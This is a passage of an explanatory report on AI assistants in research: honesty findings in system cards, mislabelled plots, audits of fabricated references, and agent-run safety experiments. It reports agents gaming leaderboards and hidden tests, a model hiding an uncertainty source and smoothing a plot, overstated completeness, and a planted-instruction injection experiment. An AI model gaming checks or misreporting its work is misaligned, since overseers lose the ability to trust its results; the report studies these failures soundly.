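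In most of these cases, the user's doubt helped because it led the model to check a record, such as the time of an alert, the activity in a session or the progress of a training run. When the model instead relied on its memory of the API documentation, its answer got worse. Asking for the log line or file behind a claim is therefore likely to work better than just asking the model to double-check.

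### Whether newer models still do this

Anthropic has reported progress since early 2026. Mashable's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on Claude Opus 4.7, quotes the company as finding "large reductions in the rate of important omissions", such as dropped caveats, compared with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In *Claude’s new model is more ‘honest’ when it messes up*, a news story on the release of Opus 4.8 that May, Anthropic acknowledges that AI models in general sometimes present their work as progress "despite thin evidence", but reports that early testers found Opus 4.8 more likely to flag uncertainty and less likely to make unsupported claims.

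The most detailed later evidence is Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In automated tests, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to falsely claim that it had completed a task. In internal use, however, it still often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, and failed to verify important claims. Anthropic considered its weaknesses more modest than those of some earlier models, but gave no counts to compare with the 60 in 886.

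However, that card also reports that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow a system prompt that told it to assert something it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. This could matter when a model drafts a methods section from a template. A template that includes "two annotators checked the labels" is close to such an instruction, and the model might well regard the sentence as harmless.

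Mythos 5.1 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, so the problem may have shrunk further. Most of the evidence comes from Claude because Anthropic publishes its internal failures in unusual detail. There is no reason to think other companies' models are free of the problem. OpenAI's Codex, for example, made up data points in the fusion project.

### Two plots with reversed labels

The Mythos Preview card also had a plot whose caption did not match the text below it. The plot shows how models respond to questions about things that do not exist, such as made-up theories. A model counted as dishonest if it rejected the false premise when asked directly but accepted it when a question assumed it. A reader noticed that the caption was "Dishonesty rate" and that Mythos Preview had the highest bar, at 80.0%. In the text below, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview was the most consistent model and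 the most likely to push back.

A few pages later, the reader found the same problem in a pair of plots captioned "Hallucination rate", which cover two sets of 500 prompts each. In one set, the model is asked to do something it has no tool for, such as running a command, and a dishonest model makes up the output. In the other, the prompt is missing something, such as an attachment. Mythos Preview again had the highest bars, but Anthropic wrote that it had the lowest hallucination rate in both settings.

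The error is almost certainly in the captions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online guide to the card, treats the bars as rates of honest behaviour, with 84.8% for Mythos Preview on the missing-tool prompts and 26.0% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic said it selected these prompts because Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate on them. That fits a hallucination rate of 74% much better than one of 26%, which would mean Opus 4.6 did best on them. If the bars do show honest behaviour, Mythos Preview hallucinated on 15.2% of the missing-tool prompts and 6.2% of the missing-context prompts.

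Nobody outside Anthropic knows how the labels came to be reversed. A person could easily have made this mistake, so it is not evidence of an AI error. Anthropic issued corrections on 8 April, the day after the card's date. The corrections fixed model names, a misattributed quotation and the findings of an outside research group, but did not mention the labels, and both captions remained in the corrected version.

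Mashable also confused the direction of these numbers. In its article on Opus 4.7, it wrote that Anthropic was recording input hallucination rates "around 90 percent". The scores were 89.5% and 91.8%, and the article itself treated higher scores as better. The corresponding hallucination rates are about 10% and 8%. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 had the lowest hallucination rate of all the tested models on one of these tests. Mashable may have made this mistake independently of the earlier captions.

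The reader who noticed the labels also uploaded the card to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether the plots had any issues. It flagged the "Dishonesty rate" plot first, and also flagged the hallucination plots. This is a single anecdote, and anyone could find the error by comparing a caption with the text around it. The reader acknowledged that such requests can produce many false alarms, and recommended asking the model to rank the problems and checking only the top three.

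## Fabricated references and the retractions they have caused

Anyone with a search engine can check whether a cited paper exists, but only the research team knows whether two people really checked its scorer. Researchers have therefore counted false references across millions of papers, which they could hardly do for false claims about tests or training runs. False references have also led to some of the clearest cases of a journal retracting (formally withdrawing) a paper because its authors had used AI carelessly.

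### How a model writes a reference without a source

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. References follow a rigid pattern, so they are easy to imitate. Suppose the team in the refusal example asks its assistant to cite a source for the claim that longer system prompts increase refusals. The model might write a surname that often appears in papers on refusals, then likely co-authors, a recent year, a title made of the topic's usual words and a conference that publishes such work. Each part fits the parts before it, but this process doesn't check whether the paper exists. References to famous papers appear many times in the training data, so the model will usually reproduce them correctly. For obscure papers, it may have learned little more than the pattern of a reference.

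*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that training on human feedback can make this worse, because it penalises "I don't know" and rewards confident answers. It cites Walters and Wilder's test of two models that are now long out of date, in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely invented.

Invented references look convincing because they usually consist of real parts. In a *Nature* feature excerpted by Longreads, the head of a company that studies such references calls them "Frankenstein" citations. The names are often well known too. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that real people named as authors in suspect references had published 68.8% more papers than those named in comparable genuine references. A reader who recognises a leading researcher's name is probably less likely to doubt the reference.

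The wording of the prompt also affects whether models fabricate references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of 69,557 citations from ten models, found no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not ask for any. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) compared 36 documents from four AI systems and found that stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references, while freer prompts more often produced unsupported claims. An instruction such as "add at least 30 references" therefore makes fabrication more likely, but removing it may only leave the weak claims uncited.

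### Why search tools invent fewer references

Some AI tools for finding literature, such as Elicit, Consensus and Undermind, almost never invent a paper. Tay, who heads data services at the library of Singapore Management University, describes a typical design:

1. A program searches an index of real papers and labels the results R1, R2 and so on.
2. The model writes its answer and cites papers only by these labels.
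3. An ordinary program checks that every label in the answer is on the list. If one isn't, the model has to try again.
4. The program adds the links and the full references from the index.

The model never writes out a reference itself, so it has little opportunity to make one up. Tay ran 100 references from Consensus and Undermind through an automatic checker, which matched 93 and flagged seven as suspicious. All seven were real works with faulty records, such as a missing identifier. With no fabricated references in a sample of 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that would be well below the rates for chatbots that answer from memory.

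A coding assistant with web access may not have this protection. It may find three real papers in a search, then write the reference list as free text and add a fourth from memory that looks the same as the others in the draft.

### Correct lists that a tool corrupts

An assistant can also introduce errors into references that were correct. In July 2026 *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, retracted a commentary about the ageing brain that it had published nine months earlier. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026), a Chinese-language article on such retractions, reports that the commentary's authors had the PubMed IDs of their sources, which are the numbers that a US database assigns to biomedical papers. They used Microsoft Copilot to turn these IDs into formatted references and did not check the result. The journal could not find most of the listed works in public databases. The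 authors had also used AI to generate a figure, which broke a separate rule of the journal.

A PubMed ID contains no information about a paper's title or authors, so the only way to turn it into a reference is to look it up. A model that skips the lookup can still produce a well-formatted reference. Similarly, if a safety researcher asks an assistant to "clean up the bibliography" and it rewrites the entries instead of copying them, it could fill in missing co-authors or page numbers from memory. An ordinary program that downloads each record by its identifier avoids this problem.

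Even a careful author can miss a fake reference that a chatbot adds during editing. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who later led the largest audit of biomedical references, describes using an AI chatbot to polish a commentary. Topaz knew that chatbots invent references and checked all the citations. After several rounds of revision, the journal's editor questioned one, which turned out to be a nonexistent paper that the chatbot had added. If a tool can change the reference list with every edit, only a check of the final version is reliable.

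### Real works cited for the wrong claim

A reference can also be real and correctly formatted but fail to support the sentence it is attached to. The refusal experiment could contain any of these three errors:

| Error | Example | Can a database search find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | A paper on refusals, credited to real researchers, that nobody wrote | Yes |
| Corrupted reference | A real title with the wrong authors or identifier | Usually, if the search compares every field |
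| Misattributed claim | A real paper that found phrase matching unreliable, cited as evidence that it works | No |

Misattributed claims can do more damage than fabricated references. A fabricated reference in the introduction may have no effect on the experiment. But if a team uses phrase matching to detect refusals because an assistant misreported what a real paper said, the refusal rates may be wrong. Finding the error would require reading the paper, not just checking that it exists.

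People misdescribed sources before they had AI assistants, and nobody seems to know how much more often it happens now. Zhao and colleagues believe that misattributed claims are more common than fabricated references. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations the "bigger and more important problem". Some newer tools compare a claim with the full text of the cited paper, but Tay notes that none can guarantee a summary is faithful.

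The two errors can occur together. An editorial in the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* paraphrased a real article by Melanie Baak and colleagues but credited the passage to a paper that did not exist. Brendan Cantwell, the paper's supposed author, confirmed to Retraction Watch that he had not written it (*Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*).

### The *Lancet* audit

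Topaz and colleagues published their audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covered 2,471,758 papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. The audit checked only references that had a PubMed ID. These made up 97.1 million of the papers' 125.6 million references, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026).

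CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a system that looked up the record for each reference's ID and compared it with the reference as printed. Where they differed, the system applied filters to remove false alarms, then searched for the printed work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It counted a reference as fabricated if the work appeared in none of them, and as an ordinary error if the work existed but had a different ID.

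The system found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The team reported the trend in two different units, which are easy to confuse:

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | The same, per 10,000 papers | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 21.8 | 51.3 (last quarter only) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36.1 | 56.9 |

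The often-quoted rise from about 4 to 57 per 10,000 papers therefore counts fabricated references. Some sources, such as 李 and 梅, misreport it as the share of papers affected, which rose to about 36 per 10,000. The figures for review articles (16.7 per 10,000) and other papers (10.6) seem to count affected papers. Across the whole audit, 11.4 per 10,000 papers were affected, which lies between these two figures, and there were 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers.

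When the team validated the system on 500 records, its precision was 91%, so about 9% of the references it flagged as fabricated were not. At that rate, about 360 of the 4,046 would be false alarms. If these are spread evenly across all papers, they add about 1.5 per 10,000 papers in every period. That is more than a third of the 2023 figure but less than 3% of the early 2026 figure, so false alarms can't explain the rise. The team did not measure how many fabricated references the system missed. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which publishes medical reviews, called the findings serious but told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about the methods.

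The audit could not determine who or what invented the references. Some probably came from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. In one surgical journal, two people were the core co-authors of 11 papers in a single year, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references on topics from gene editing to gut bacteria. Paper mills may also use language models, so these explanations can overlap. Changes in which journals the archive includes could also have contributed.

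A few nonexistent references are older than chatbots. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced one to papers dated 2019 and 2021. Google Scholar can create an entry for a work just because another paper cites it, so later authors may find the entry and copy it.

Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. Many of the papers were recent, and in most cases nobody had yet looked for the problem, so publishers probably hadn't refused to act.

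### A second audit with much higher rates

Zhao and colleagues also published their audit in May 2026. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and three preprint archives, where authors post papers before peer review. They searched for each title in two large databases and found matches for 95.1% of the references. Then they removed items that were not academic works, corrected titles that their software had misread and looked up the rest in Google Scholar.

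Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources. The researchers therefore used the rate before late 2022 as a baseline and treated only the excess as fabricated. This method estimates the total but can't identify which references are fabricated. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science) and 1.91% on SSRN (mainly social science and law). Assuming these rates held until December, the researchers estimated a total of 146,932 fabricated references for 2025.

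For PubMed Central alone, they estimated 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025. That is twice as many in one month as the *Lancet* audit found in three years. Converting both results to the same units shows the size of the gap:

| | *Lancet* audit, last quarter of 2025 | Zhao and colleagues, PubMed Central, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as fabricated | A reference found in none of four databases | Unmatched references above the earlier baseline |
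| Share of checked references | about 0.013% | 0.27% |
| Per 10,000 papers | 51.3 | about 1,400 |

The main reason is probably that the *Lancet* audit left out references without a PubMed ID. A paper that doesn't exist has no ID of its own, so the audit could find it only if the reference had a false one, which a model might have made up or a publisher's software might have taken from a similar paper. Most invented references should therefore be among the 28.5 million excluded, which were 23% of the total. If all of Zhao and colleagues' excess were among them, about 1.2% of the excluded references would be fabricated, which doesn't seem implausible.

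Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high, because it includes references that became harder to match after 2022 for reasons other than AI. For example, authors may now cite more software, web pages or very new papers that the databases have not yet added. Still, there is fairly good evidence that AI is a major cause. Unmatched references were more common in papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing, and in arXiv fields with more such papers (a correlation of 0.44). The true rate in PubMed Central is probably much closer to 0.27% than to 0.013%.

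In all the audits, the steepest rise in fabricated references began in mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to the 100 to 200 days a journal takes to publish a paper. But preprints appear within days, and they show the same delay. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that the rise came when assistants began to search the web and add citations automatically. If so, web search without a check of the final reference list may have made the problem worse by encouraging people to leave citations to the assistant.

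In both audits, most affected papers had only a few fabricated references. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% had one or two, although one cancer paper had 18 of the 30 that the system checked. Fabricated references are therefore usually mixed with real ones, and a quick look at the list is unlikely to reveal them.

### Machine-learning papers and arXiv's penalty

The arXiv rate of 0.39% is the most relevant to AI safety, because many safety papers appear there. arXiv papers in the study had about 30 references on average, so this is roughly one fabricated reference for every eight or nine papers. Computer science had a higher rate than most fields, and papers by one author or a small team had substantially higher rates than those by large teams. Last authors on affected arXiv papers had also published 62% fewer earlier papers than last authors on comparable ones. Many independent safety projects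 have small teams and last authors with few earlier papers.

arXiv's moderators reject some of these papers, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of fabricated references get through. Peer review does not remove many more. When they followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to publication in a journal, 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there.

According to Tay's summary, *GhostCite* (2026) examined 56,381 papers from leading AI, machine-learning and security venues between 2020 and 2025. About 1.07% of them (roughly 600) contained invalid or fabricated citations, and the rate rose by 80.9% in 2025. In its survey of 97 researchers, 41.5% said they copied reference entries without checking them. Sakai and colleagues (2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at a single conference in late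 2025.

GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection tools, reported 100 invented references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and more than 50 at ICLR 2026, both leading machine-learning conferences. Flags from such tools need checking by hand. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* describes a test of a competing tool in which GPTZero wrongly flagged 1,358 genuine citations.

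Books have the problem too. Springer Nature retracted a machine-learning book after it could not verify 25 of the 46 references.

In 2026 arXiv clarified that it may ban authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check AI-generated text. Such evidence includes invented references, placeholder data and chatbot remarks left in the paper. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept the author's papers before arXiv will post them. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced this on social media and confirmed it to *Nature*, but Tay found no formal page about it on arXiv's website. The ban would be a heavy penalty for a small safety group that publishes mainly through arXiv, and one unchecked reference list could trigger it.

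### What the retractions have in common

In the *PNAS* case, the authors could explain exactly how the false references arose. Most other cases are less clear.

In December 2025, a Springer Nature journal retracted a paper on 40 years of falling fertility in Hong Kong because AI had invented some of the paper's references. The journal had published it two months earlier. According to 李 and 梅, the first author was a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong. The supervising author, a professor there, requested the retraction and stepped down as associate dean. The university said it would deal with the student under its disciplinary rules.

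In May 2026, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper on how biased algorithms could worsen inequality in healthcare. The paper contained false references. Its sole author, an American high-school student, had used AI to find and understand sources and had not checked the references before submitting. The journal also found signs that someone had manipulated the peer review, but refused to give details. The case is therefore weak evidence about what normal reviewers miss.

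The journal's two editors and their deputy wrote the editorial that credited Baak's work to a nonexistent paper. At least nine of its 31 references had the wrong authors or journal or did not exist. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the authors to verify the references and retracted the editorial on 12 November 2026 because their answers did not resolve the concerns, as Retraction Watch reported in *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026). AI is the most likely explanation, but the authors have not confirmed that they used it.

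In these cases, the authors were responsible for a reference list that nobody had checked against the sources. The people who could most easily have noticed the false references were often outsiders. Cantwell and another professor named in the editorial knew immediately that they had not written the papers credited to them. Journals rarely tell scholars who have been falsely cited, but the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to all six whom a retracted article had cited this way, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026).

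Retraction can also be slow. In *BERA's delusional, self-serving retraction statement*, Vainker complains that the British Educational Research Association (BERA) took nine months to retract a paper with 21 fake references. The association has now retracted 19 articles from its main journal. Vainker alleges that many more of its papers need action, according to Times Higher Education's *Retractions ‘must be the start of AI slop clean-up’, says critic*.

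### Whether to retract or correct

Editors and researchers disagree about when journals should retract a paper over a fabricated reference. In a commentary published with the *Lancet* audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue that journals should retract any paper that contains one. They say authors are responsible for the whole paper, and the threat of retraction would make them check more carefully. Topaz and David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, would retract only if the reference matters to the conclusions. Topaz thinks many cases of one or two fabricated references are "likely honest mistakes", for which a public correction is fairer.

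For a paper that reports an experiment, Topaz and Resnik's rule seems more sensible, since deleting a fabricated reference from the introduction does not change the data. But it does show that nobody checked at least part of what the AI wrote. If the same assistant wrote the code, that is a good reason to examine the code before deciding that a correction is enough.

Publishers' practices vary:

- Taylor & Francis returns manuscripts with suspicious references to their authors, and usually rejects them if there are more than a few or if the problem affects the paper as a whole.
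- PLOS does not automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent. In May 2026 it was still exploring automatic screening.
- The *Science* journals already check references automatically and said they had found no fabricated ones in their published papers.
- *Biology of Sport*, a Polish journal, decided to correct its editor-in-chief's papers instead of retracting them. The editor denied using AI, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references*.

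Topaz and colleagues want every publisher to check references automatically before peer review. Topaz told 林 that the technology is ready and the obstacles are cost and established routines.

### Whether fabricated references are disappearing

On 28 November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". This is plausible because models have improved, more assistants search before they answer, and a program can check a reference list in minutes. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said the model invented fewer citations (Information for Practice, *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?*).

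However, progress has been uneven. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that only some companies' newer models had improved. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting tasks. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but the later GPT-5.1 did significantly worse than they had, inventing 6.57% of its citations. Newer models also cited more cases per document, which leaves more to check. GPT-5.1 is about a year old and the test covered law, so current models may do better on scientific papers.

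The audits can't settle the question, because their data end in August 2025 and February 2026, when the rates were still rising. Even if models stopped inventing references tomorrow, some would still appear for months in papers already under review. Those already published would remain in the literature, where authors can copy them and new models can learn them.

### Why retraction counts can't rank the errors

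The retractions described here all involved references. This doesn't show that AI assistants make errors in references more often than in code or statistics, because errors in references are easier to find. Anyone can check a reference from the published paper in a minute. To find an error in the analysis, a reader needs the code, the data, often the transcripts, several hours and a reason to be suspicious. Readers of the *JAMA* trial, for example, could not tell from the published article that someone had mistakenly reversed the group codes.

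Suppose that 1,000 papers contain a fabricated reference and another 1,000 contain a serious coding error. If readers notice 20% of the fabricated references and 1% of the coding errors, and every error they notice leads to a retraction, journals will retract 200 papers for references and 10 for code. Fabricated references would then appear 20 times as common as coding errors in the retraction records, although the two were equally common. Coding errors are also more likely to change a paper's conclusion, so the 10 papers retracted for code could have done more harm than the 200 retracted for references.

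Retractions caused by AI-written code would be hard to count even if journals found all the errors, because a coding error doesn't reveal AI use the way a fabricated reference often does. Readers of the retraction notice would see only "coding error" unless the authors had recorded which lines the assistant wrote and disclosed this.

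## Two independent safety experiments run mostly by an AI agent

In 2026, two people each independently let an AI agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, carry out most of a small safety experiment. Florian Dietz published a positive result in February. The other person, who writes as faul_sname, got many results, decided not to trust them, and published a short note explaining why.

### Dietz's experiment

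Dietz's idea, called Deliberate Epistemic Uncertainty, is to keep a model permanently unsure whether its situation is real or a test, so that it always has a reason to behave well. To narrow this to a question it could test in a day, Claude asked whether a model gets better at noticing a planted bad instruction when the system prompt warns that someone may have tampered with its input.

The experiment used 50 tasks in which a model gives advice, for example on marketing, investments or hiring. The planted instruction was a note, supposedly from an earlier session, that recommended something like favouring the company's own products. There were ten such notes. Each task ran under four conditions:

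| | No planted note | Planted note |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | What does the model report when nothing is wrong? | Does it notice the note? |
| Warning | Does the warning change what it reports? | Does the warning help it notice the note? |

This came to 400 runs across two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. In every run, the model first had to list its three most likely biases or bad impulses. Eight more Claude Code sessions then scored each list from 0 to 3 on whether it identified the planted note, and also graded whether the model had followed the note. The whole project took about a day, including about two hours of Dietz's time.

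| Model and condition | Clearly identified the problem (2 or 3) | Called the note planted (3) | Report quality (1–5) | Followed the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, no warning | 90% | 54% | 4.20 | 0% |
| Claude, warning | 100% | 82% | 4.54 | 0% |
| GPT-4o, no warning | 52% | 4% | 2.70 | 30% |
| GPT-4o, warning | 82% | 14% | 3.26 | 6% |

Dietz wrote a brief introduction to the post, and Claude wrote the rest. It concluded that the warning had a robust effect on both models, "though much larger for Claude".

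### Recalculating the results

That comparison depends on the threshold. Claude gained more at the strict threshold (28 points against 10), but GPT-4o gained more at the moderate one (30 points against 10). Claude could not have gained more than 10 points at the moderate threshold because it started at 90%. The difference between the two models' gains is about 1.7 standard errors at the strict threshold and 2.0 in the opposite direction at the moderate one, so the data don't show that the warning helped either model more. A reader could have found the contradiction by comparing the conclusion with the summary at the top of the post, which gives only the moderate figures.

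Claude listed as a limitation that the sample was too small for fine-grained significance testing. But 50 runs per condition are enough for a simple test. The first p-value below comes from Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts but treats the two conditions as separate groups. Since the same 50 tasks appear in both, a paired test would fit better.

| Comparison | No warning | Warning | p, separate groups | p, paired, least favourable case |
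|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude identified the problem | 45 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0.056 | 0.063 |
| GPT-4o identified the problem | 26 of 50 | 41 of 50 | 0.003 | 0.014 |
| Claude called the note planted | 27 of 50 | 41 of 50 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| GPT-4o called the note planted | 2 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o followed the note | 15 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 0.003 | 0.008 |

An exact paired test needs the raw data because it depends on how many tasks changed in each direction, but the totals limit the possibilities. With the warning, Claude identified the problem in all 50 tasks, so the five tasks that changed must all have improved, which gives p = 0.063. For GPT-4o, the result is significant even in the worst case, in which 24 tasks improved and 9 got worse.

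Each model shows a clear effect at one threshold and a doubtful one at the other. The last row is probably the most useful result for safety, because it is easier to judge whether a model followed the note than whether it noticed it. All these p-values assume the tasks are independent, but the tasks shared only ten notes. According to the post, the notes varied enormously in difficulty, so a few of them could account for much of the effect.

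### Problems in the design and the write-up

A larger sample would not fix the comparison. The warning told the model that its inputs might be part of a test, but also that some text might be designed to cause bad behaviour and that it should report any impulses against its values. The other condition had no such instructions. A plain "watch for suspicious instructions and report them" might have worked just as well without making the model uncertain about being tested, so the experiment needed a third condition with a prompt like that to isolate Dietz's idea. In the refusal example, a team makes the same planning error by comparing a new prompt with no prompt at all.

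The post's design table also describes the no-warning condition as a test of whether the model notices the note "without being told to look". But every run asked the model to list possible biases and bad impulses, which is close to telling it to look. This may be why Claude noticed so many of the notes without the warning.

The post's results are hard to reconcile with what it calls its most striking qualitative finding. Claude wrote that no GPT-4o response questioned whether the note was legitimate, but the graders gave nine GPT-4o responses the top score, which the post defines as explicitly identifying the note as planted from outside. Both can be true only if those nine responses called the note external without doubting its legitimacy. Otherwise, either the graders were too generous or the summary is wrong.

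The post discloses that the graders had read the experiment's design and knew the hypothesis. They also knew which runs had no planted note, so their finding of no false detections in those runs is weak evidence. Each of the eight graders took a batch of 50 responses, which matches the experiment's eight combinations of model and condition, with 50 runs each. If each grader received one combination, a difference in strictness between two graders would also look like an effect of the warning. Dietz did not publish how the batches were made up.

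### The problem that affected 68% of runs

In a separate note about the process, Dietz disclosed that a data-quality issue had affected 68% of runs and that only one of the eight graders had flagged it. Dietz also credited one grader with catching a parsing bug, which Dietz later confirmed. The bug may be the same data-quality issue, but the note doesn't make that clear.

If the 68% refers to all 400 runs, 272 were affected. Each grader had a batch of 50, so at least six graders must have handled affected runs, and at least five of those did not report the problem. The eight graders, all copies of the same model, therefore gave much less protection than one would expect from that many.

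The post does not mention the issue in its results or its list of limitations. In the note, Dietz counts catching such errors as a human contribution, but does not say whether the affected runs were repaired or graded again before Claude calculated the published results, so it is unknown whether the results table contains the error. Claude's gain at the moderate threshold depends on five runs, so even a small effect on the grades could change it.

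The raw data might settle this, but the link to the code and data at the end of the post reads "[repository link]", which looks like an unfilled placeholder.

The post is also inconsistent about who did the work. In the introduction, Dietz wrote that Claude designed, ran and evaluated the experiment on its own. In the closing paragraph, Claude credited "human-directed design decisions and critical review throughout". Dietz's note supports Claude's account. For example, Claude started to write a grading script instead of using separate agent sessions, as the two had agreed, and Dietz stopped it.

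### A project its author could not judge

faul_sname's project was in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. It concerned soft prompts, which are strings of numbers placed before a model's input in the same position as ordinary words. A soft prompt can steer a model effectively, but nobody can read it. faul_sname wanted to know whether a soft prompt could be approximated by a weighted mix of ordinary prompts:

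log p(next token) = w₁ × log p(next token | prompt 1) + w₂ × log p(next token | prompt 2) + … + a constant

People could understand a soft prompt that produces praise if it turned out to be roughly 0.8 times "Write a positive review" minus 0.4 times "Write a negative review".

Before the run, faul_sname published Claude's plan for it. The first phase was a known-answer test, in which the program would take apart an ordinary prompt instead of a soft one. If that prompt was already in the list, the correct answer would be a weight of one for it and zero for every other prompt. The second phase added noise and included a rule for when to stop. The agent would train a real soft prompt on a small open model only after these two phases. The plan was unclear about how many prompts the list should contain. A commenter misunderstood this point, and faul_sname later acknowledged that it had also confused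 Claude.

Claude then worked for about 36 hours on a machine with one graphics processor, mostly running inefficient training code. faul_sname was present for a couple of those hours. Claude produced a lot of output, and much of it looked solid in its research log, but it had often skipped obvious follow-up tests without saying so. faul_sname also compared the log with the scripts and found that the connection was sometimes tenuous.

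Most of the work that faul_sname checked contained no obvious mistakes, but surprises were frequent enough that faul_sname did not trust the unchecked parts. faul_sname also lacked the expertise to catch every error and wrote that reviewing AI-written code was much worse in an unfamiliar field. The published note gives tentative answers to the research questions ("kinda", "kinda" and "not really"), with a warning that they are not reliable. It contains no tables or figures and doesn't report the result of the known-answer test.

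That test would have been especially useful here, because someone can read its result without understanding the code. A failure would have saved most of the 36 hours, although passing would not have shown that the later phases were sound.

### What each person could check

Dietz's material was easier to check. Anyone can read a planted note and a model's reply and decide whether the reply mentions the note, so a person could have graded a sample by hand in two hours. Readers could also have found most of the errors in the write-up by comparing the summary with the conclusion, or the qualitative claims with the table. They could not have found the data-quality issue if Dietz had not disclosed it.

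Checking one result in faul_sname's project meant understanding the mathematics, the training code and the usual controls in the field. If faul_sname had published Claude's log as a paper, readers would have seen a tidy series of experiments. They would have had to open the scripts to learn that some of the experiments differed from their descriptions in the log.

Both authors deserve credit for voluntarily describing these problems. Such errors go unrecorded when people don't look for them or don't report them, so these two cases can't show how often agent-run experiments go wrong.

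Expertise makes a large difference, but only when the expert checks the details. In Anthropic's *vibe physics*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 on a theoretical physics paper, which took two weeks instead of the usual year and went through more than 110 drafts. At one point, Claude could find no more errors when asked to double-check. Schwartz then discovered that it had dropped one of the three sources of uncertainty from a plot because it looked too large, and had smoothed the curve to make it look nicer. Schwartz knew what the plot should contain, whereas faul_sname could not have relied on such knowledge.

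Experts can also object to choices that aren't bugs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One question, from researchers including staff at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use. It planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

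The code worked, and the researchers found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented results. The expert, David Africa, still rejected the paper because the traits it studied looked hand-picked and the results seemed to follow from "post hoc choices". The second paper was also rejected. The reviewers may have been harsher because they knew an AI had written the papers and because they had their own preferred approaches. But a supervisor who checked only whether the code matched the log would have missed their main objections.

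### Supervisors who misjudged their own runs

Three runs at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, suggest that researchers can both overrate and underrate an agent's work. According to *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, four to six Claude agents worked on one problem in each run for up to about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred results to a leaderboard.

In the first run, the agents taught a model artificial concepts. The researcher reported that the run had gone well, and the scores rose steadily. The team then used "check-ins", copying an agent's conversation partway through and asking the copy what it was trying to achieve. One agent had decided the score was mostly noise and had submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row, hoping one would score well by chance. Another had stopped using the public test and was optimising directly against the hidden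 one.

The opposite happened with a run meant to collect evidence for a blog post. The researcher had dismissed its second attempt, in which agents kept resubmitting the same text to a noisy AI judge, but the check-ins showed stretches of real research in it. One agent, restarted with no memory of the competition, began gathering and analysing data from a discussion forum, but went back to trying to raise its score as soon as it lost first place.

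An agent can lie in a check-in, as the Arcadia team acknowledges, so the answers are best used to decide which submissions to read. Even honest descriptions became hard to follow. In the remaining run, the agents looked for ways to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, that would survive further training. Late in that run, they gave their submissions titles such as "completes the keying x meta 2x2". The run was the most successful of the three, but the team found it hard to verify.

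### A safety paper that passed review

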